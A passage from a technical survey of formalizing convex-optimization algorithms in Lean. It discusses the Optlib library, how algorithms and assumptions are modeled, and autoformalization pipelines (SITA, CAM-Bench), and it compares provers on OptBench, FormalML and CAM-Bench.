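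Because the energy decreases, the constraint violation and the changes in $A_2x_2$ tend to zero, and the iterates stay bounded if $A_1$ and $A_2$ have full rank. This doesn't yet prove that the iterates converge. In finite dimensions, bounded iterates have a convergent subsequence, and its limit satisfies the KKT conditions because limits of subgradients are again subgradients. With this limit as the reference solution in $\Phi$, the energy tends to zero along the subsequence and, since it never increases, along the whole sequence. The Lean theorem states that `x₁`, `x₂` and `y` converge to three points that together satisfy the KKT conditions. Its proof uses compactness, subsequences and limits of subgradients instead of division by $k$ and conversion between number types.

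The formal statement is narrower than the ADMM theorem in many textbooks because it requires $f_1$ and $f_2$ to take real values everywhere. Practitioners often let $f_2$ be infinite outside some set to impose a second constraint, such as $x_2\ge0$, and the Lean theorem doesn't cover that case. The restriction does simplify the assumptions. Slater's condition requires a feasible point in the interior of the domain, so when the domain is the whole space, any feasible point satisfies the condition. Lower semicontinuity is also redundant, because a convex function with finite values on a finite-dimensional space is continuous.

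One assumption in the Lean description of the problem looks wrong as printed. The field `nonempty` should express that a solution exists, but it requires a feasible point that minimizes $f_1+f_2$ over the whole space rather than over the feasible points. The example above has no such point, because its unconstrained minimizer, $(3,0)$, is not feasible. The error probably doesn't affect the convergence argument, which works from a KKT triple assumed in a separate hypothesis. But anyone applying the theorem to the example would first have to prove something false.

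### How Optlib represents an algorithm

Optlib describes an algorithm as a *class*, a named bundle of data and facts. The one for gradient descent in the first-order paper contains the following, with the fields renamed and put in a different order here:

```lean
class GradientDescent (f : E → ℝ) (f' : E → E) (start : E) where
  L : NNReal                                 -- smoothness constant
  L_pos : L > 0
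  has_grad : ∀ p, HasGradientAt f (f' p) p
  lipschitz : LipschitzWith L f'
  step : ℕ → ℝ                               -- step sizes
  step_pos : ∀ k, step k > 0
  x : ℕ → E                                  -- the iterates
  x_zero : x 0 = start
  x_succ : ∀ k, x (k + 1) = x k - step k • f' (x k)
```

The iterates here are an infinite sequence, and the last line is a fact about them, so the code computes nothing. LeanDojo's *TorchLean API* documents another design, in which one gradient step is a function that takes a point and returns the next one. Either design works for gradient descent, but Optlib's has an advantage for methods whose next point is a minimizer, because Lean has no ready-made value for "the minimizer of this function" when there may be several or none. Optlib therefore defines the proximal operator through a property, `prox_prop f x p`, which holds if $p$ attains the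 minimum in the definition of $\operatorname{prox}_f(x)$. The proximal gradient class requires each new iterate to have this property. If several points qualify, the theorem covers any choice among them. The ADMM class treats its two minimizations in the same way and also assumes that each has only one solution.

The assumptions for the proximal gradient method were later moved out of the class and into the theorem statement. In the first-order paper, the class contains the sequence, the update rule, the convexity of both functions, the bound on the step size and the existence of a minimizer. The convergence theorem's only visible hypothesis is then "let `alg` be a proximal gradient method". This is convenient for someone who uses the theorem, but a reader who wants to compare it with its source has to open the class and check a dozen fields. In the version that Li and colleagues use for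 SITA, the class contains only the step size, the iterates and the update rule, and the theorem lists convexity, differentiability, the Lipschitz condition and the step-size bound one by one. The theorem no longer assumes that a minimizer exists, and neither does the theorem for gradient descent.

Classes also let users reuse a theorem for a concrete problem. The lasso minimizes $\frac12\|Ax-b\|^2+\mu\|x\|_1$, where $\|x\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries. Its proximal step has an explicit formula, which moves each entry toward zero by a fixed amount. A user writes a class containing that formula, then proves an `instance`, a declaration that every object of the lasso class is also a proximal gradient method. Given lemmas that check the assumptions, proving that the lasso algorithm converges then takes a few lines. The formal version requires the matrix $A$ to be nonzero,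 because the step size is 1 divided by the norm of $A^{\!\top}A$. The usual description of the lasso lacks this condition.

### What had to exist first

Stating the gradient descent theorem in Lean required a definition of the gradient, which Mathlib lacked. Mathlib had derivatives, but in the form used in general analysis, where the derivative of $f$ at $x$ is a linear map that takes a direction and returns a number. Lean therefore rejects $x-\alpha f'(x)$, which subtracts a map from a vector. In a complete inner product space, the Riesz representation theorem gives exactly one vector $g$ such that $f'(x)(h)=\langle g,h\rangle$ for every direction $h$. Li and colleagues defined the gradient as this $g$, and their definition is now part of Mathlib.

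Subgradients took more work because it isn't obvious from the definition that a convex function has any. The proof that they exist at interior points separates two convex sets by a hyperplane, using a version of the Hahn–Banach theorem already in Mathlib. The optimality conditions for proximal steps also need the Moreau–Rockafellar theorem, by which the subgradients of $f_1+f_2$ are exactly the sums of a subgradient of $f_1$ and a subgradient of $f_2$. Li and colleagues proved it for functions that are convex on the whole space, to avoid difficulties at the boundary of the domain. To prove that proximal points exist, they assumed that closed and bounded sets are compact, which is true in a Hilbert space only if it is finite-dimensional. This assumption isn't necessary for convex functions, so the Lean theorems that use proximal steps are less general than the known ones. The gradient descent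 theorem holds in any Hilbert space, whereas Fawzi's version is for $\mathbb R^n$.

The block-structures paper covers both ADMM and block coordinate descent, which updates one group of variables at a time. The paper analyzes block coordinate descent for nonconvex functions, and most of its new theory is for that method. ADMM's KKT conditions use the convex subgradients from the earlier paper. For nonconvex functions, Li and colleagues had to define subgradients through a lower limit of difference quotients. In Lean's real numbers, a lower limit that should be infinite defaults to zero, as division by zero does, so they moved the definition to the extended real numbers, which include $\pm\infty$.

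Pairs of variables, which a textbook writes as $(x,y)\in\mathbb R^n\times\mathbb R^m$, were another obstacle. Mathlib's default product of two spaces gives a pair the larger of its components' norms, so $(3,4)$ has norm 4. No inner product produces that norm, and defining a gradient requires an inner product. The authors had to switch to a different product type, in which $(3,4)$ has norm 5, and then prove rules for taking subgradients block by block. They describe subdifferentials on the product space as one of the hardest parts of the project.

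The two papers appeared as preprints about a year apart, with six and seven authors. The library's page, optsuite's *optlib*, lists 22 people, most of them students from Peking University or from summer schools there in 2023 and 2024. To keep track of the parts, the first team drew up a blueprint, a graph that shows which definitions and lemmas each theorem depends on. Besides the algorithms discussed here, Optlib covers the subgradient method and optimality conditions for constrained problems. Newton's method and stochastic gradient descent are still planned.

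Much of that effort went into shared foundations, so dividing it by the number of theorems would overstate the work needed for one more algorithm. Two other projects give a rough scale. Zhang (2025), in *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory*, proved the convergence of two learning algorithms with random updates in three months of part-time work, starting with no knowledge of Lean and using language models as tutor, search engine and prover of small lemmas. *A Domain-Specific Harness for End-to-End Automation of Optimization Research* describes the AutoOPT development of August 2026, which has 22 source files and 7,384 lines for one accelerated gradient method. Only one layer of it, an energy argument for the algorithm, is a counterpart of the Nesterov proof above. The development also includes a theorem about the algorithm's continuous-time limit and the special functions that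 this requires.

Isabelle users have begun to separate the parts that convergence proofs share. *First-Order Methods for Smooth Convex Optimization in Isabelle/HOL* (Lyu, 2026) puts the quadratic upper bound, the descent step and the telescoping argument into separate layers, so that later proofs can import them and add only what is specific to their algorithms.

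## Translating algorithms, definitions and theorem statements

Optlib's contributors chose their representations by hand and sometimes changed them later, for example by moving the assumptions of the proximal gradient method out of its class. A language model formalizing a textbook page has to make the same choices before any proof exists to test them. A poor choice usually compiles, and the problem may appear only thousands of lines later, when a proof step turns out to be impossible. It may also never appear, because Lean accepts a complete proof even if the formalized algorithm differs slightly from the textbook's.

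### Functions, relations and minimizers

Optlib describes gradient descent as any sequence that satisfies the update equation. The alternative is a recursive function:

```lean
noncomputable def gd (f' : E → E) (γ : ℝ) (x₀ : E) : ℕ → E
  | 0 => x₀
  | k + 1 => gd f' γ x₀ k - γ • f' (gd f' γ x₀ k)
```

This definition constructs the sequence, so the sequence exists, whereas a relation may have no sequence that satisfies it. For example, if the update is $x_{k+1}=\operatorname{prox}_g(x_k)$ with $g(u)=-u^2$, each step must minimize $-u^2+\frac12(u-x_k)^2$ over $u$. This function has no minimum, so no sequence satisfies the relation. Any claim about all such sequences is then provable, including an absurd convergence rate. Convexity of $g$ excludes this example, but for a nonconvex problem a careful translator also proves that at least one sequence exists.

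When a step of an algorithm is itself a minimization, defining the algorithm as a recursive function in Lean requires selecting a minimizer with the axiom of choice and providing a default value in case none exists. The theorem then covers only the selected minimizer, and a real solver may return a different one.

Optlib avoids choosing a minimizer by treating minimality as a property of a point. In Mathlib, the property `IsMinOn f s p` means that $f(p)\le f(u)$ for every $u$ in `s`, but it doesn't require `p` to be in `s`. For example, $-5$ satisfies this property for $f(u)=u$ on the interval from 0 to 1. A model that translates "$p$ minimizes $f$ over $X$" therefore has to add `p ∈ X`.

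Many written proofs use only the minimization's optimality condition, such as $x-p\in\partial g(p)$ for a proximal step. Putting that condition in the algorithm's definition would avoid having to prove it, but would turn a derived fact into an assumption. Wang and colleagues designed ProofLoom to keep the minimization as the definition and record the condition as a lemma to be proved.

Some algorithms also store more than the current point. One method in Guanghui Lan's textbook on stochastic optimization stores a gradient for each component of the objective and refreshes one of them per step. The convergence proof requires each stored gradient to be the gradient at its stored point. Refreshing preserves this relation but cannot create it, so the Lean model must impose it at the start. The interface in Wang and colleagues' case study allowed arbitrary initial gradients, which blocked the proof.

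### Real and extended-real values

Optlib's ADMM theorem accepts only real-valued functions, so it doesn't cover constraints expressed through infinite values. SITA's template for the proximal gradient method has the same limit because it covers minimizing $f+h$ only with `h : E → ℝ` convex on the whole space. Replacing infinity with any finite number doesn't work, because a function that jumps from 0 to that number isn't convex.

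Lean's type of extended reals, `EReal`, can express such a constraint directly, but its arithmetic is harder to work with. Mathlib defines $\infty-\infty$ as $-\infty$ in this type, so if $f$ is infinite everywhere, the gap $f(x_k)-f(x^*)$ is $-\infty$ and satisfies every convergence bound. Textbooks exclude such functions by requiring $f$ to be *proper* (finite somewhere and never $-\infty$), and the formal statement must do the same. Tactics like `nlinarith`, which did much of the algebra in the gradient descent proof, don't work on extended reals.

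A compromise is to keep $f$ real-valued and specify the feasible set separately, as in `ConvexOn ℝ s f`. Ordinary algebra then works, but every lemma requires a proof that its points belong to `s`. This suits methods that keep their iterates feasible, but it is more awkward when an algorithm evaluates a gradient outside `s`, where the value of $f$ in Lean may be meaningless.

### Sampling in stochastic mirror descent

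Randomness adds choices that a deterministic algorithm doesn't have. Mirror descent replaces the squared distance in a gradient step with a Bregman divergence, built from a convex function $h$:

$$V(x,y)=h(y)-h(x)-\langle\nabla h(x),y-x\rangle.$$

For $h(x)=\frac12\|x\|^2$ this is $\frac12\|x-y\|^2$. The stochastic method draws a sample $\xi_t$, computes a gradient estimate $G(x_t,\xi_t)$, and sets

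$$x_{t+1}=\arg\min_{x\in X}\;\gamma_t\langle G(x_t,\xi_t),x\rangle+V(x_t,x).$$

Suppose $g(x)$ is a subgradient of the objective $f$ at $x$, and write $\delta_t=G(x_t,\xi_t)-g(x_t)$ for the noise. For any comparison point $u$ in $X$,

$$f(x_t)-f(u)\le\langle G(x_t,\xi_t),x_t-u\rangle-\langle\delta_t,x_t-u\rangle.$$

The minimization in the update gives a bound on the first term on the right that holds for every possible run. The bound includes $V(x_t,u)-V(x_{t+1},u)$, which telescopes when summed over $t$, as the squared distances did for gradient descent. The noise term has no such bound, so the proof requires it to have expectation zero.

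That takes the bridge lemma described earlier, because the textbook assumes unbiased estimates only at fixed points and $x_t$ is random. In the form that Wang and colleagues give it, the lemma conditions on the earlier samples:

$$\mathbb E[G(x_t,\xi_t)\mid\xi_1,\dots,\xi_{t-1}]=g(x_t).$$

The argument is easiest to follow when each sample takes finitely many values. Fix one possible history $H$ of earlier samples, and let $z$ be the value of $x_t$ that it produces. Then

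$$\mathbb E[G(x_t,\xi_t)\mid H]=\sum_s P(\xi_t=s\mid H)\,G(z,s)=\sum_s P(\xi_t=s)\,G(z,s)=g(z).$$

The first equality holds because the history determines $x_t$. The second requires the new sample to be independent of the history. The last is the textbook assumption, which applies only if $\xi_t$ has the distribution specified there. With continuous samples, the sums become integrals, and the argument also needs measurability and integrability.

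The Lean model therefore needs fields roughly like the following. Here `ω` is one outcome of all the randomness, `μ` is the probability distribution of `ω`, `P` is the distribution of a single sample, and `past t` is the information in the samples before step `t`.

```lean
  x_start  : ∀ ω, x 0 ω = x₀
  adapted  : ∀ t, Measurable[past t] (x t)
  fresh    : ∀ t, Indep (past t)
               (MeasurableSpace.comap (ξ t) inferInstance) μ
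  same_law : ∀ t, μ.map (ξ t) = P
  unbiased : ∀ z, Integrable (G z) P ∧ ∫ s, G z s ∂P = g z
```

The field `adapted` means that $x_t$ depends only on earlier samples. This is a lemma to prove if a recursive function defines the iterates, but it may have to be an assumption if a relation defines them. When a step has several minimizers, a sequence could satisfy the relation even if the choice of minimizer depends on future samples. A strongly convex $h$ rules this out by making the minimizer unique, but measurability must still be proved.

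The `Integrable` condition is needed because Lean sets the integral of a non-integrable function to zero. Without the condition, noise too heavy-tailed to have a mean could count as unbiased wherever $g(z)=0$. The estimate at the random point $x_t$ must also be integrable, which doesn't follow from integrability at each fixed point.

Leaving out `fresh` makes the step false. Wang and colleagues show this with an accelerated method from Lan's textbook, whose assumptions, read literally, allow dependent samples. They minimize $x^2/2$ from $x_0=0$ using the estimates $G(x,Z)=x+Z$, where $Z$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. Every step reuses the same $Z$, but the estimate is still unbiased at each fixed $x$. With their parameters the method reduces to gradient descent with step size $\frac14$, so $x_1=-Z/4$. Relative to the minimizer 0, the noise term at $x_1$ is $Z\cdot(-Z/4)=-\frac14$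 in every run. The iterates approach $-Z$ instead of 0, and the expected squared gradient averages about 0.211 over the first five query points, above the printed bound of $\frac16$.

A model can also write an assumption that is stronger than the proof needs. Another of Lan's proofs describes the noise as independent of the point at which the algorithm queries the gradient. Wang and colleagues give a case where the noise is $w\zeta$, with $w$ equal to $\frac14$ or $\frac34$ depending on the history and $\zeta$ a fresh random sign. The noise has magnitude $w$, so it isn't independent of $w$, but it still averages to zero given the past. Fresh samples are enough for the proof, and requiring the noise itself to be independent would exclude legitimate algorithms.

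One shortcut is to put the conditional identity into the model as a hypothesis. The convergence theorem is then more general in one respect, since it also covers dependent samples that satisfy the identity. But anyone starting from the textbook's assumption must still prove that it implies the identity, which is a central step of the written argument. In ProofLoom's evaluation, a development that assumes a central step can score at most 5 out of 7.

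### Recovering missing textbook context

Unlike the mirror descent task, textbook exercises often don't state their assumptions. The pipeline that Long and colleagues built for CAM-Bench rewrites each exercise as a self-contained claim in ordinary mathematical language before translating it.

The pipeline removes hints and background stories from the exercise, then looks for references. When it finds one, such as "Algorithm 16.4" or "(16.76)", it retrieves that item from the book and follows the item's own references up to a fixed depth, skipping anything already on the current path. A model then inserts the retrieved text into the exercise, starting with the deepest items. It may add conditions that the book leaves implicit, such as matching dimensions or a nonzero denominator, but only if the source or the meaning of the existing formulas supports them.

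One of the published examples asks the reader to program Algorithm 16.4 for quadratic programming and apply it to problem (16.76). The algorithm refers to a linear system, (16.58), so the pipeline inserts the problem, the algorithm and the system. But the resulting text ends with the formula for a parameter $\sigma$ and omits the next iterate, so nobody could write the update rule from it. The exercise also asks for a computation, and the pipeline's review rules put such tasks on hold unless the source supports a precise claim to prove.

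That review removes more exercises than any other stage. A language model compares each rewritten exercise with the original and accepts it, marks it for revision or holds it. It initially accepted 410 of 1,550 exercises (26.5%). It marked 211 for revision, most often because the rewriting had changed the task or left a term undefined. Of the 929 on hold, 512 were unsuitable for Lean, 351 lacked context that the pipeline had not recovered, and 66 had unreadable reviewer output. The pipeline dropped the 351 that lacked context and tried to repair the others.

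| Review | Exercises reviewed | Accepted |
|---|---:|---:|
| First review | 1,550 | 410 |
| After repair of those marked for revision | 211 | 93 |
| After repair of those on hold, without the 351 | 578 | 338 |

The accepted exercises total 841, which is 54.3% of the original pool.

The pipeline splits each exercise into typed blocks: hints, definitions, optimization problems, algorithms and theorems. Hints normally produce no code. An algorithm becomes either a function that computes one step or a predicate that valid runs satisfy. Theorems end in `sorry` in place of a proof, since proving them is the benchmark task.

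Another published example shows why separate blocks help. The problem is to minimize $-\log(a^{\!\top}x)-\log(b^{\!\top}x)$ over vectors $x$ with nonnegative entries that sum to 1, where the $a_k$ are positive and decreasing and $b_k=1/a_k$. The exercise asks for the KKT conditions and for a proof that $x=(\frac12,0,\dots,0,\frac12)$ is optimal. The pipeline produces four definition blocks, one problem block and two theorem blocks. Defining the KKT conditions in general, separately from this problem, matters for the first theorem. If a translator defined them by the explicit formulas the exercise asks for, the theorem would be true by definition, and proving it would not require computing a gradient.

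The model translates one block at a time and cannot change the blocks already accepted, so a repair to one block doesn't break another. If the code fails to compile, a model patches it using Lean's error messages. Once the code compiles, a reviewer checks it against the block's text. If the two don't match, the code is rewritten and compiled again. The pipeline keeps a record of failed patches and rejects rewrites that drop a quantifier or weaken the conclusion.

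Long and colleagues report that the final review judged 92.5% of candidate Lean declarations usable. The benchmark's 778 exercises are 92.5% of 841, so the percentage may count exercises rather than declarations. About half of the original 1,550 remain in the benchmark.

The judge at both stages was a language model, and Long and colleagues describe its verdicts as diagnostic signals rather than the only test of correctness. In *MathAtlas*, Patel, Arias and colleagues (2026) tested such judges on 200 Lean translations from graduate mathematics textbooks. The judges agreed with human labels on 56% to 86% of items, depending on the model and prompt. Those books are mostly pure mathematics, so the error rate on optimization exercises may differ. Repeated repair gives a judge more chances to accept an unfaithful statement. If it does so 20% of the time, and its errors on successive versions are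 independent, a statement that stays unfaithful has a 67% chance of passing within five reviews.

Patel and colleagues also tested translation without an elaborate pipeline, counting an output as correct if it compiled and a judge found it faithful. The best systems reached 16.7% on definitions and 9.8% on theorem statements, but only 2.6% on about 700 items with the deepest chains of prerequisites. Adding nearby text from the book did not help, and the best score on definitions fell from 16.7% to 15.2%. The systems were open-weight models without the tools of a coding agent, so these results are a poor guide to the strongest systems of late 2026. They do suggest that supplying context isn't enough unless something also turns it into definitions that Lean can use.

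### Concrete problems from abstract templates

Li and colleagues give SITA a human-written Optlib template and a plain-language description of a specific problem. The template contains a general problem, an algorithm, the conditions for convergence and a convergence theorem. SITA writes the specific objective and update rule, an `instance` linking them to the template, lemmas verifying the conditions, and a convergence theorem that applies the general one.

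Logistic regression, which fits a model to labels $b_i=\pm1$ and feature vectors $a_i$, shows what this involves. Its loss is $\sum_i\log(1+e^{-b_ia_i^{\!\top}x})$. Both gradient descent and the proximal gradient method need the gradient, which is

$$\sum_i\frac{-b_ia_i}{1+e^{\,b_ia_i^{\!\top}x}}.$$

The text of the SITA paper wrongly puts a minus sign in the exponent. For a correctly classified point far from the boundary, the term should be nearly zero, but the printed formula gives nearly $-b_ia_i$. The generated Lean code has the correct sign. To prove the instance, the system must show that this explicit update agrees with the template's update, which uses Mathlib's `gradient f`. A wrong sign would make that impossible, so the instance tests the translation if its proof contains no `sorry`.

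The test set has 42 problem-algorithm pairs: nine each for gradient descent, the proximal gradient method and block coordinate descent, eight for Nesterov's method and seven for ADMM. Li and colleagues compared SITA with direct generation by the same two base models, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. The table shows the share of each kind of output that compiled.

| System | Definitions | Theorem statements | Instances | Whole files |
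|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| V3, direct | 27.9% | 28.0% | 22.8% | 0% |
| R1, direct | 62.8% | 25.6% | 25.7% | 0% |
| SITA with V3 | 91.0% | 86.7% | 90.8% | 27.2% |
| SITA with R1 | 93.8% | 95.6% | 95.4% | 57.14% |

The last figure corresponds to 24 of the 42 files, but these files may contain `sorry` in theorems and instances. If errors remain after repair, the pipeline inserts `sorry`, and if that fails, a model rewrites the file as something harmless that compiles. Among files that compiled, the system completed 51.23% of the proofs, with rates from 20% for ADMM to 63.28% for Nesterov's method. Since a file has about ten lemmas and theorems on average, most files probably still had gaps.

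To assess meaning, Li and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 score each file from 0 to 100 over 16 rounds. SITA with R1 scored 76.9, while R1 alone scored 46.0. The score also depends on compilation errors and missing proofs, so it doesn't measure how many of the compiled statements were faithful.

With SITA's full pipeline, 57.14% of whole files compiled. Without advice retrieved from a store of earlier Lean errors, the share fell to 45.8%. Replacing the worked example for the same kind of algorithm with a generic one lowered it to 9.5%. SITA therefore depends heavily on a person having formalized a similar case, and would be much less useful for an algorithm that Optlib doesn't contain.

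Type mismatches caused many of the remaining failures. For classification with exponential loss, the model added the current iterate, a point in Lean's Euclidean space, to the output of a matrix product, which Lean treats as a plain list of coordinates. Lean rejected the sum, and the repair loop never produced the needed conversion. For an image-denoising problem solved by ADMM, the template required a continuous linear map where the source has a matrix $D$. The model's attempt to convert the matrix was close, but the file failed because it lacked one correct line, `LinearMap.toContinuousLinearMap (Matrix.mulVecLin D)`.

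## Completion rates when the formal statement is given

SITA's output can fail in the translation or in the proofs, and its scores don't distinguish between the two. A benchmark that supplies the formal statement tests only the proofs. Between September 2025 and May 2026, researchers released four benchmarks of roughly this kind for optimization and neighboring fields. The best single-model scores on them range from 6% to 63%. Much of that spread comes from differences in what counts as one problem and how many attempts the model gets.

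### Pass@k

Suppose a model writes four proofs of the same theorem and Lean accepts one of them. Someone who had run only one of the four, chosen at random, would have had a 1 in 4 chance of getting a proof. With two of the four the chance is 1 in 2, because three of the six possible pairs include the good one. In general, if $c$ out of $n$ recorded attempts succeed, the estimated chance that $k$ attempts include a success is

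$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom nk,$$

and pass@k is the average of this number over all problems.

How fast the score rises with $k$ depends on how difficulty varies between problems. If a model had a 5% chance on every problem, 32 independent attempts would solve 81% of them. If it had a 50% chance on a tenth of the problems and no chance on the rest, pass@1 would again be 5%, but pass@32 would reach only 10%. Real provers are closer to the second case. In tests by Long and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 5.14% of problems at pass@1 and 19.28% at pass@32. Most of the problems still unsolved after 32 attempts seem to be beyond the model's ability.

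A large $k$ is also easier to justify for Lean proofs than for written ones, because Lean rejects failed attempts automatically, whereas someone would have to find the right one among 32 written answers.

### Whole proofs and single tactics

Suppose a model gets each step of a 20-step proof right 90% of the time. A whole-proof generator, which sees no feedback until the script is finished, would succeed with probability $0.9^{20}$, or about 12%. A step-level prover that proposes four tactics at each step and continues from one that works would almost always succeed.

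This arithmetic overstates how well the search works. Lean reports immediately whether a tactic runs, but not whether the new goal is any closer to a proof, so the search needs a way to choose among goals. In best-first search, the program keeps a list of the goals reached so far, scores each using the probabilities the model gave to the tactics that led to it, and expands the highest-scoring one. If the model gives high probability to tactics that run but make no progress toward a proof, the search can use up its whole budget on them.

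### OptBench

Li and colleagues built the 400 problems of OptBench from lemmas and proof fragments in Optlib. The basics category covers facts such as Taylor expansion in many dimensions, the convexity category covers subgradients and proximal operators, and the algorithm category contains pieces of convergence proofs. The table gives each prover's score at its largest budget. All five models are small, with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The first four date from 2025 and OptProver from April 2026.

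| Prover | Budget | Basics (121) | Convexity (135) | Algorithms (144) | All (400) |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Kimina-Prover-7B | pass@256 | 10.74% | 16.30% | 5.56% | 10.75% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | pass@256 | 19.01% | 31.85% | 6.25% | 18.75% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-8B | pass@256 | 19.01% | 32.59% | 8.33% | 19.75% |
| BFS-Prover-V2-7B | pass@32 | 36.36% | 44.44% | 16.67% | 32.00% |
| OptProver | pass@32 | 55.37% | 62.22% | 48.61% | 55.25% |

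The first three models write whole proofs, and the other two search tactic by tactic. For those two, "pass@32" means a cumulative search budget rather than 32 written proofs, so the amount of computation differs between rows. Even with its smallest budget, pass@1, OptProver solved 37.75% of the problems, almost twice the share that the best whole-proof model solved in 256 attempts.

Every prover did worst on the algorithm category, which has 144 problems. Goedel-Prover solved 12 of them, BFS-Prover 24 and OptProver 70 (48.61%). The problems are fragments rather than full convergence theorems, so OptProver's rate is not the share of such theorems it can prove.

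The problems vary a lot in difficulty. One is to prove that an injective linear map has kernel zero. DeepSeek's prover took about twenty lines, unfolding the definitions and working with individual elements. OptProver took one line, citing a Mathlib lemma that states exactly this result.

Neither the whole-proof models nor BFS-Prover solved the harder problem of showing that adding $\frac12\|u-x\|^2$ to a convex function of $u$ makes it strongly convex with $\mu=1$. This strong convexity is why a proximal step on a convex function has at most one solution. The whole-proof models also failed to prove $a+\sup f=\sup(a+f)$ for extended real numbers, where the proof must handle infinite values and a supremum over the empty set.

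Optlib's proofs were online before these models came out, so some of the answers may have been in the training data. This can't have helped the whole-proof models much, since they scored below 20%.

### How textbook proofs made a prover worse

OptProver started as BFS-Prover-V2-7B, a model trained mainly on olympiad-style problems. To teach it optimization, Li and colleagues used language models to formalize two textbooks, one on real analysis and one on convex analysis, which gave about 2,000 theorems and 43,000 pairs of a goal and the tactic applied to it. After fine-tuning on these pairs, the model solved fewer OptBench problems than before. Pass@1 fell most when the training data included the convex analysis book, the more relevant of the two. Removing the samples to which the model assigned the lowest probability helped only a little.

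Their explanation is that the model picked up the style of the textbook proofs without learning when each tactic is useful. It then proposed tactics that Lean accepted but that did not advance the proof, and these crowded better ones out of the search. One of their examples is the inequality

$$\sum_i\left(u_i\log\frac{u_i}{v_i}-u_i+v_i\right)\ge0\qquad(u_i,v_i>0).$$

A tempting tactic splits off $\sum_i v_i$ as a separate sum. The new goal is equivalent, but it can lead to an attempt to prove that each part is nonnegative, and the first part may not be. For a single term with $u=1$ and $v=2$, the whole expression is about 0.31, while the part without $v$ is about $-1.69$.

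The remedy was to train the model mostly on proofs it had found itself, a method called expert iteration. In each round, the model searches for proofs of known theorems, Lean filters out the failures, and the successful proofs become training data for the next round. The theorems came mainly from Mathlib, supplemented by nearly 7,000 translated problems in analysis and linear algebra. The textbook material stayed in the training data. Two rounds raised pass@32 on OptBench from 32% to 50%, with most of the gain in the first.

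A further stage trained the model to rank tactics. At each goal on the path of a finished proof, the tactic $a_w$ that led to the proof is the preferred one. The rejected tactic $a_l$ is one that the search tried at the same goal without finding a proof, either because Lean reported an error or because the budget ran out. Training then minimizes

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(a_w\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_w\mid s)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(a_l\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_l\mid s)}\right),$$

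where $s$ is the goal, $\pi$ the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ a frozen copy from before this stage, $\sigma$ the logistic function and $\beta$ a constant. The loss falls as the model shifts probability from $a_l$ to $a_w$, relative to the frozen copy. Some of the rejected tactics would have worked with a longer search, and Li and colleagues penalize them anyway because they want short searches.

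They also reduced the influence of tokens to which the frozen copy gives low probability, because these make training unstable. A token's weight is roughly 1.08 divided by its perplexity, up to a maximum of 1. For example, a token with probability ¼ has perplexity 4 and so a weight of 0.27. With both refinements the score reached 55.25%, which is 21 more problems solved than with expert iteration alone, 11 of them in the algorithm category.

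Most of the improvement therefore came from expert iteration, which fits the explanation about style but doesn't prove it. The textbooks also supplied only about 2,000 of the roughly 60,000 theorems in the final training data, and language models had written the textbook proofs, perhaps badly. Despite its specialization, OptProver matched the original model on miniF2F at pass@32 and solved 49 ProofNet problems instead of 42.

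### FormalML

A mathematician using Lean may want help with single steps more than with whole lemmas. For *FormalML*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) extracted 4,937 such steps from human-written proofs, 2,907 from Optlib and 2,030 from a library on probability and generalization bounds. Their program records the goal before and after one or more lines of a proof and turns the change into a small theorem.

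In the published examples, the old goal becomes the hypothesis and the new goal the conclusion. The original proof needs the reverse, since a tactic is valid if the new goal implies the old one. The direction makes no logical difference for steps that rewrite a goal into an equivalent one. Some of the extracted theorems involve little mathematics. One from the ADMM proof has as hypotheses $a+b=1$ and a long equation containing $(a+b)z$, and its conclusion is the same equation with $1z$ instead.

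Even so, the 7-billion-parameter provers of 2025 rarely found these steps on the first attempt. On the optimization half, the best model, STP, scored 28.45% at pass@1 and 65.19% at pass@32. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 scored 65.08% at pass@32 when it wrote Lean code directly, but only 37.39% when it first reasoned at length in ordinary language. Long reasoning helps such models on olympiad problems, but here it often obscured a one-line rewrite.

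The two search-based provers stayed below 28%, the opposite of the OptBench result, possibly because most FormalML problems need only one line of proof, which leaves a whole-proof generator little room for error and makes search less useful. The test also used an older version of BFS-Prover than OptBench did, with at most 400 proposed tactics per problem. Neither benchmark supports a general ranking of the two designs.

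The whole-proof models also did worse on problems taken from longer segments. With 128 attempts, STP solved 55.5% of the problems from three-line segments and 33.36% of those from five-line segments. For problems that need an existing lemma, Yang and colleagues gave the models ten candidates that included the correct ones, which helped some models. DeepSeek-Prover-V2, without long reasoning, improved from 58.37% to 69.29%, whereas STP did slightly worse than it had without candidates.

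### CAM-Bench

CAM-Bench uses textbook exercises, and Long and colleagues tested large general-purpose models on it rather than small specialized ones. An exercise can contain several theorems, and a model gets credit for the exercise only if it fills every `sorry` in the file. The scores date from May 2026.

| Model | pass@1 | pass@8 | pass@32 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 5.78% | 12.85% | 19.67% |
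| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.14% | 12.47% | 19.28% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (preview) | 6.04% | 14.27% | 18.38% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.96% | 7.98% | 11.70% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.28% | 0.56% | 2.25% |

The ranking depends on the number of attempts, $k$. Gemini leads at one attempt and at eight but comes third at 32. Claude's score rose by almost four points between 16 and 32 attempts, so it had not leveled off by 32.

Long and colleagues then ran GPT-5.4 as an agent that could search the library, run fragments of a proof in Lean, read the errors and revise, for up to 40 turns. Its score rose from 11.70% to 44.00%. They credit compiler feedback and tool use. This is plausible, but the paper describes the baseline in two incompatible ways. One passage describes 32 independent attempts, while the experimental settings describe up to 32 repair turns per `sorry`, with Lean's error messages and a library search. If the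 second description is right, both setups had feedback and search, and the gain must come from how the agent used them, for example by testing a fragment before committing to a whole proof.

The agent also probably ran on a subset of the 778 exercises, since no whole number of successes out of 778 gives 44.00% (342 gives 43.96% and 343 gives 44.09%). If the subset was a random sample of about 200, the standard error would be around 3.5 points, far too small to explain the difference.

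The agent used about 1.96 million tokens per exercise, against 0.26 to 0.70 million for the baselines. The difference may disappear when measured per solved exercise. By that measure, the agent used about 4.5 million tokens, and the GPT-5.4 baseline, which solved 11.70% of the exercises, used between 2.2 and 6 million, depending on where its token use fell in the baselines' range.

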